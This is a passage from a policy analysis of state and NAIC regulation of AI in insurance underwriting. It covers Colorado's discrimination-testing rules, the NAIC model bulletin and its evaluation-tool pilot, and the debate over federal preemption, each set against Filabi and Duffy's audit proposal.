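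The legislature has meanwhile made the 2021 act more important. In May 2026 it replaced the state's general AI law, which covers fields from employment to housing. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions from January 2027. It treats insurers subject to the 2021 act as compliant in their insurance business, even if the division never adopts a test. The exemption lists insurers and their affiliates but not independent vendors, and the new law requires courts to divide fault between a system's developer and its user in cases under state anti-discrimination law. The new law may therefore reach some of the companies that Filabi thought regulators could not, if the anti-discrimination laws apply to the insurance decision.

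### New York and Connecticut

New York took a looser approach. In July 2024 its Department of Financial Services issued a circular letter on AI and external data in underwriting and pricing. The letter covers all insurers authorised in the state, health maintenance organisations and some others, whereas the 2019 letter addressed life insurers, according to Locke Lord's *New York DFS Issues Circular Letter No. 7*. According to Alston & Bird (2024), insurers must carry out and document a three-step assessment before relying on such systems, and the letter also covers corporate governance and transparency. The letter is guidance, though Hinshaw, in *NYSDFS Issues Final Circular for Insurers on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), takes it as a signal of what the department will enforce. New York therefore has an assessment in use, while Colorado, which tried to specify the statistics, has none that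 it can require insurers to report.

Connecticut has taken steps that resemble the Filabi-Duffy sequence. Since 2022 it has required insurers based in the state to certify their use of data every year, Morelli notes. In December 2026 it proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims (Rodriguez, 2026).

### A fixed threshold or the insurer's own test

Filabi and Duffy have described Colorado's law more than they have judged it. Duffy and Filabi (2022) say in *State Insurance Legislators at the Forefront of Regulating AI* that the law directs the commissioner to make insurers show that their algorithms do not unfairly discriminate. They also mention New York's 2019 letter and a Rhode Island bill similar to Colorado's law, but do not say which approach they prefer. It was early to state a preference, since they published the article on 1 April 2022, six weeks after Colorado's first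 meeting on the rules.

They returned to testing two years later, at a summit their employer held on 2 April 2024. The American College of Financial Services' *Insights and Highlights* (2024) describes their session but does not separate what each of them said. It contrasts an "objective" method, such as a 5% threshold for disparate impact on race, with a "subjective" one in which insurers develop their own tests. The 5% figure matches the one in Colorado's draft, then six months old, though the account does not name the state. The session did not settle which method to use or who should have the authority to decide.

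The threshold is objective only in the sense that anyone can apply it and get the same answer. Somebody still had to choose five points rather than three, points rather than ratios, and which controls to allow. Colorado has since ended up close to the other option by default. Its insurers must still look for racial discrimination and remedy it, but they choose their own methods and don't have to describe them in their annual reports.

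### Does "principles-based" fit?

Regulators often distinguish principles-based rules, which state an aim and leave the method to the company, from prescriptive rules, which specify the method, test or threshold. Filabi warned the legislators about strict or quantitative rules, which could suggest that she favors the principles-based approach, but according to NCOIL, she had just said that certification and audits would allow "some learning throughout the process."

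But at the same session Duffy had criticised both general bans on unfair discrimination, which are about as principles-based as a rule can be, and factor-by-factor rules, the classic prescriptive method. She and Filabi favoured testing as an alternative to both. When they criticised New York in 2021, they objected that it had prescribed too little.

Their framework is quite strict about some things, such as industry-wide standards and an independent audit. Filabi is flexible about the content of the standards, which she seems to have wanted industry and regulators to revise as they learned. The term "principles-based" accurately describes only that part of her position.

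Even there, she eventually needs numbers. An auditor who finds a six-point gap in approvals has to know whether that is acceptable. If the standard doesn't set a limit, the auditor has to choose one, and two auditors may choose differently. So her warning makes most sense as a warning against setting a number too early or in a form that is hard to change. Colorado's experience is discouraging. The division put its threshold in a draft regulation, which is easier to revise than a statute. It consulted widely and heard the industry's alternative, but more than two years later it had not adopted any number.

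Colorado's draft was also weaker than Filabi's proposal in that insurers would have run the tests themselves and reported the results. Self-testing is a tolerable risk when the formula is fixed, because the division could ask for the data and repeat the calculation. The more freedom a standard gives insurers over method, the easier it is for them to choose a test they will pass. Filabi's preference for flexible standards therefore makes the outside auditor more necessary, and neither Colorado's draft nor its governance rules provided for one.

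## The NAIC's model bulletin compared with Filabi's proposal

While Colorado was trying to write a test, the NAIC was drafting a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI for every state. The bulletin, which NAIC members adopted on 4 December 2023, contains no test. It is a template that a state's insurance commissioner fills in with the local statutes and sends to every insurer licensed there. The commissioner does not need a vote of the legislature, which probably helped the bulletin spread. Mills (2026) reports in *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* that 23 states and Washington, D.C., had adopted it by early 2026.

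### What regulators expect under the bulletin

The NAIC (2023) reminded insurers of duties they already had under state versions of five older model laws, which cover unfair trade practices, claims settlement, corporate governance disclosures, property and casualty rates, and examinations of how insurers treat customers. It created no new offence, and the duties are the same whether a person or an algorithm makes the decision. At a minimum, decisions must not be "inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious, or unfairly discriminatory." The rating law applies only to property and casualty insurance, so a life insurer's underwriting falls mainly under the ban on unfair trade practices.

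The NAIC's new expectation was that every insurer keep a written program for the responsible use of AI, run by senior managers who answer to the board. The program should cover each system from design to retirement, in every part of the business from marketing to claims, and should include telling consumers when AI is in use. The final text is firmer than the draft regulators discussed at their August 2023 meeting, which only encouraged insurers to adopt a program, as Lawson, Hopkins and Wang point out in *NAIC Considers Use of and Reliance on Third-Party AI Systems*.

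The insurer's own assessment of the risk to consumers determines how much control a system needs. A chatbot that gives office hours needs less control than a model that declines applicants. The insurer should keep an inventory of its predictive models, document how it built them, and check them for drift, the loss of accuracy when new applicants no longer resemble the people in the training data.

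The NAIC is less strict about testing for discrimination. It "encourages" insurers to develop and use tests for errors, bias and potential unfair discrimination, but it doesn't specify a method. It gives more detail on validation, such as comparing a model's performance before and after launch. That comparison would show whether the model still predicts well, but a model can predict well and still disadvantage a racial group.

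Under the NAIC's model bulletin, an insurer that buys data or an algorithm should check that the resulting decisions will meet the legal standards that apply to the insurer. "Where appropriate and available," its contracts should let it audit the vendor or see a qualified auditor's report, and should require the vendor to cooperate with regulators.

Examiners may ask about all of this even if the insurer has no written program. If an applicant who buys cigarettes for her father is charged a smoker's premium, an examiner could ask where the insurer got the card data, how it vetted the vendor, what thresholds it used and how it validated the model. The insurer would have to explain more than that the system had classed her as a smoker. But the NAIC says its goal is "not to prescribe specific practices," and insurers may show in other ways that they obey the law.

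### The proposal beside the bulletin

Filabi does not appear to have commented publicly on the bulletin. Her employer, the American College of Financial Services, called it a "blueprint" for state regulators in a May 2024 article about a panel at its AI ethics summit. She was not on the panel, and the article includes no comments from her. The comparison here is therefore not hers, and she might weigh the points differently.

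| | Filabi and Duffy's proposal | The NAIC's bulletin |
|---|---|---|
| Common standards | Industry-wide standards for accuracy, actuarial significance and outcomes | A common list of topics, with measures and thresholds left to each insurer |
| Certification before use | The algorithm's designer certifies that it meets the standards | None, though the insurer should have its own approval process |
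| Independent audit | Periodic audit by an outside party | Internal audit, with possible examination by the regulator |
| Outcome targets | A target that industry and regulators agree on | None beyond compliance with existing law |
| Vendors | Vendors certify their own products | The insurer answers for what it buys |
| Legal force | Legal mandates | Guidance on existing law, in states that issue it |

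The bulletin and Filabi's proposal differ most on outcomes. The NAIC wants insurers to guard against an "adverse consumer outcome," which it defines as a decision that harms a consumer in a way that violates insurance standards. Lawful harms therefore don't count. In most states, these include the harm to Black and Hispanic applicants in Filabi and Duffy's 2021 example of credit and criminal records. An insurer in those states could run an exemplary AI program, discover the disparity and do nothing about it.

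The bulletin almost by definition misses Filabi's category of "social implications," the effects of lawful and accurate decisions. The NAIC still cites its 2020 principles, which made insurers accountable for a system's impacts, as a source of guidance. The bulletin handles what Filabi called mistakes much better because it covers inaccurate decisions, such as a model labeling a non-smoker as a smoker.

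The 2021 white paper recommended model clauses for vendor contracts, backed by outside audits, and the NAIC adopted a mild version of this idea. The weakness of the NAIC's version is that a small insurer may lack the bargaining power to get audit rights from a large vendor, and the phrase "where appropriate and available" lets the insurer sign without them. The Insured Retirement Institute, a trade group, raised the problem of unwilling vendors in its comments on the draft.

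The NAIC has since begun work on regulating vendors directly. In December 2025 one of its working groups released a draft framework for companies that supply data and models, according to Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update* (2025). Vendors would have to register, so that regulators could identify them and hold them to minimum governance requirements. In March 2026 the group still expected to require registration but agreed to discuss narrowing which vendors must register, according to Mondaq's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026). If states adopt it, the framework would address Filabi's complaint about the chain of companies behind an insurer far better than the bulletin does.

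Under the bulletin, a regulator probably could not fine an insurer merely for lacking an AI program. It would have to show that the insurer breached one of the underlying statutes. The mandates that Filabi and Duffy wanted would have more legal force, but each state would have to pass a law or write a formal rule, which can take a long time, as it has in Colorado.

### The dispute over whether governance is enough

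The Center for Economic Justice commented on the draft bulletin (NAIC, 2023), and Birny Birnbaum, a consumer advocate there, complained that the bulletin did not address proxy discrimination. The complaint is accurate, since the adopted text never uses the term. In 2020, by contrast, regulators had added language to the principles encouraging insurers to take proactive steps against proxy discrimination, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'*.

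Peter Kochenburger, a visiting law professor at Southern University Law Center, had admired the principles. In August 2023 he told the drafting committee that the bulletin left their promise "largely unfulfilled," as InsuranceNewsNet's *State insurance regulators grapple with how and whether to regulate AI* reports. He thought it did little more than add detail to the principles, and that regulators had missed a chance to tell insurers what they need to do and document.

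The regulators defended their approach by arguing that good management prevents much of the harm. In the bulletin they say that governance, risk controls and internal audits play a core role in keeping AI-driven decisions lawful. They were also unsure how much more they could ask for. In the committee's final debate, one speaker doubted that it was yet possible to identify some of AI's unintentional effects. The committee argued to the end over the word "bias," which the adopted text uses but does not define. Iowa abstained from the vote to send the bulletin to the full membership.

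The defence is reasonable but incomplete. An insurer that does not know which models it runs cannot test them, and Colorado's survey had found insurers with almost no governance. But Birnbaum's complaint still applies, because even an insurer with excellent governance would not learn from the bulletin what proxy discrimination is or how to look for it. Filabi and Duffy are not in a strong position to make this complaint, since they did not settle in their white paper whether the law should forbid proxy discrimination or any disparate impact.

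In May 2025 the NAIC's working group on big data and AI asked whether to go further and write a model law. It wanted to know whether the country needed uniform statutory requirements, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Update on NAIC's Consideration of AI Model Law for Insurers* (2025). Filabi and Duffy would presumably say yes, since their plan includes mandates. The NAIC (2025) received 33 written responses from state insurance departments, consumer representatives, trade organisations and others, and 15 organisations spoke at a meeting that August. Opinion was split, and one of the questions was whether existing laws and the bulletin were already sufficient.

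NCOIL, the legislators' group that Filabi and Duffy had addressed in 2022, proposed its own model act on AI in 2025, and the industry objected. The NAIC's working group heard an update on the proposal while discussing its own next steps, according to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2025). When the NAIC described its work on AI in March 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation* (2026), it listed surveys, the principles, the bulletin and a tool for examiners, but did not mention a model law.

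### The evaluation tool

The tool is a set of questionnaires that examiners can send to insurers. The working group has renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to reduce confusion about its purpose. It is not a certification program, a rating system or a new law, as PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) explains. Regulators do not have to use it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* (2025).

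Hilton (2025) reports in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that the industry still resisted. In February 2026, Coral Manning, a Wisconsin regulator, suggested wording clarifying that the governance questions were not meant to create new requirements, according to minutes from the NAIC (2026).

The NAIC (2026) presented version 5.0 of the draft on 31 August. It has four parts:

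- Exhibit A asks how many AI systems the insurer uses in each part of its business and how many of its models directly affect consumers. Regulators can also request a full inventory, with the risk each model would pose before any controls.
- Exhibit B covers the written AI program. Among other things, it asks whether people independent of the developers test the models, and how the insurer oversees vendors.
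- Exhibit C asks about individual high-risk models, including who built each one, whether the insurer can modify it, how the insurer tests its outputs for problems such as unfair discrimination, and when it last did so.
- Exhibit D asks which data the models use and where the insurer got them.

Exhibit D's list of data includes criminal convictions, personal financial information, zip codes and social media, so an examiner would learn if an insurer relied on the inputs that worried Filabi and Duffy. The list has no separate entry for shopping records, though a regulator could add one.

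Twelve states joined the pilot, which began in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Some used the questions in examinations already planned, and others sent them as a separate questionnaire. Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* advised insurers to treat a request as "a de facto early exam-style inquiry" that might influence later examinations.

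The pilot's results so far mostly concern the questionnaire itself. After feedback from the pilot, the drafters tightened definitions and added questions about explainability, how insurers decide what is material, and how they control vendors' systems. In its summer updates, the NAIC did not report what insurers' answers revealed about discrimination, and regulators will keep the answers confidential.

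In August, Edin Imsirovic of the insurance rating agency AM Best told the working group that insurers typically tell him they do not use AI for underwriting, or that they monitor it if they do. Most of what he hears about governance comes in conversation, and he has not seen much documentation. This is one analyst's impression, since AM Best does not collect such information formally, but it is not encouraging more than two and a half years after the NAIC told insurers to put their programs in writing. Imsirovic also warned that two companies with the same policy can have very different governance in practice.

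The working group planned two more rounds of public comment before considering version 7.0 for adoption at the NAIC's fall meeting. *NAIC Advances Capital, Solvency Measures at Summer Meeting* (2026) lists the meeting for 14–17 November in Dallas.

### How close the tool comes to an independent audit

A state examiner has some advantages over the auditor Duffy described to legislators in 2022. An insurance department is independent of the companies it examines, can demand information and can punish violations. It may also bring in outside specialists.

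But examiners using the tool collect insurers' descriptions of their tests and don't test anything themselves. In an invented example, a model wrongly classes 3% of white non-smokers and 6% of Hispanic non-smokers as smokers. Filabi's auditor would compare the model's decisions with separate evidence of who smokes, and would find the difference in error rates if the auditor also had data on ethnicity. An examiner using Exhibit C would read the insurer's account of its testing. If the insurer had checked only overall accuracy, the examiner would miss the difference, though they would see that nobody had compared the groups.

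The model might not appear in Exhibit C, because insurers set their own criteria for high risk. The examiner could still find it in the inventory and challenge the rating. Insurers will also be difficult to compare, since each state can change the questions and may let companies decide which systems are important enough to report.

The tool is therefore more like preparation for an audit than an audit itself. A regulator could use it to choose which models to audit, and already has the power to investigate further. But to judge the findings, the regulator would need a standard for outcomes, which neither the bulletin nor the tool contains.

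### The case against federal preemption

All of this depends on the states remaining free to regulate insurers' use of AI. President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, and Congress has considered a moratorium that would restrict or delay state rules. The NAIC opposed any such preemption for insurance in its March 2026 paper, arguing that state law already applies to decisions by algorithms and vendors, that regulators are supervising them, and that a moratorium would leave gaps and undermine the McCarran-Ferguson Act.

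The point about gaps is strong, because the Federal Insurance Office does not regulate insurers and could not simply take over. The NAIC's claim that states supervise AI in a "highly coordinated and consistent manner" is harder to accept, because fewer than half of them had adopted its bulletin. But the bulletin's modest legal basis may be an advantage. Depending on its wording, a moratorium on AI rules could threaten Colorado's act without affecting an unfair trade practices law that applies to any method of underwriting.

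Filabi and Duffy also objected to protection that varies from state to state, so a supporter of preemption could quote them. But they wanted national standards within the state-based system, written through the NAIC and backed by legal mandates. A moratorium without federal standards would make the states more alike by stopping those that had gone furthest.

*Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Congress had stalled and states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warning. That November, California's insurance department asked insurers for information on their use of AI and planned a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).
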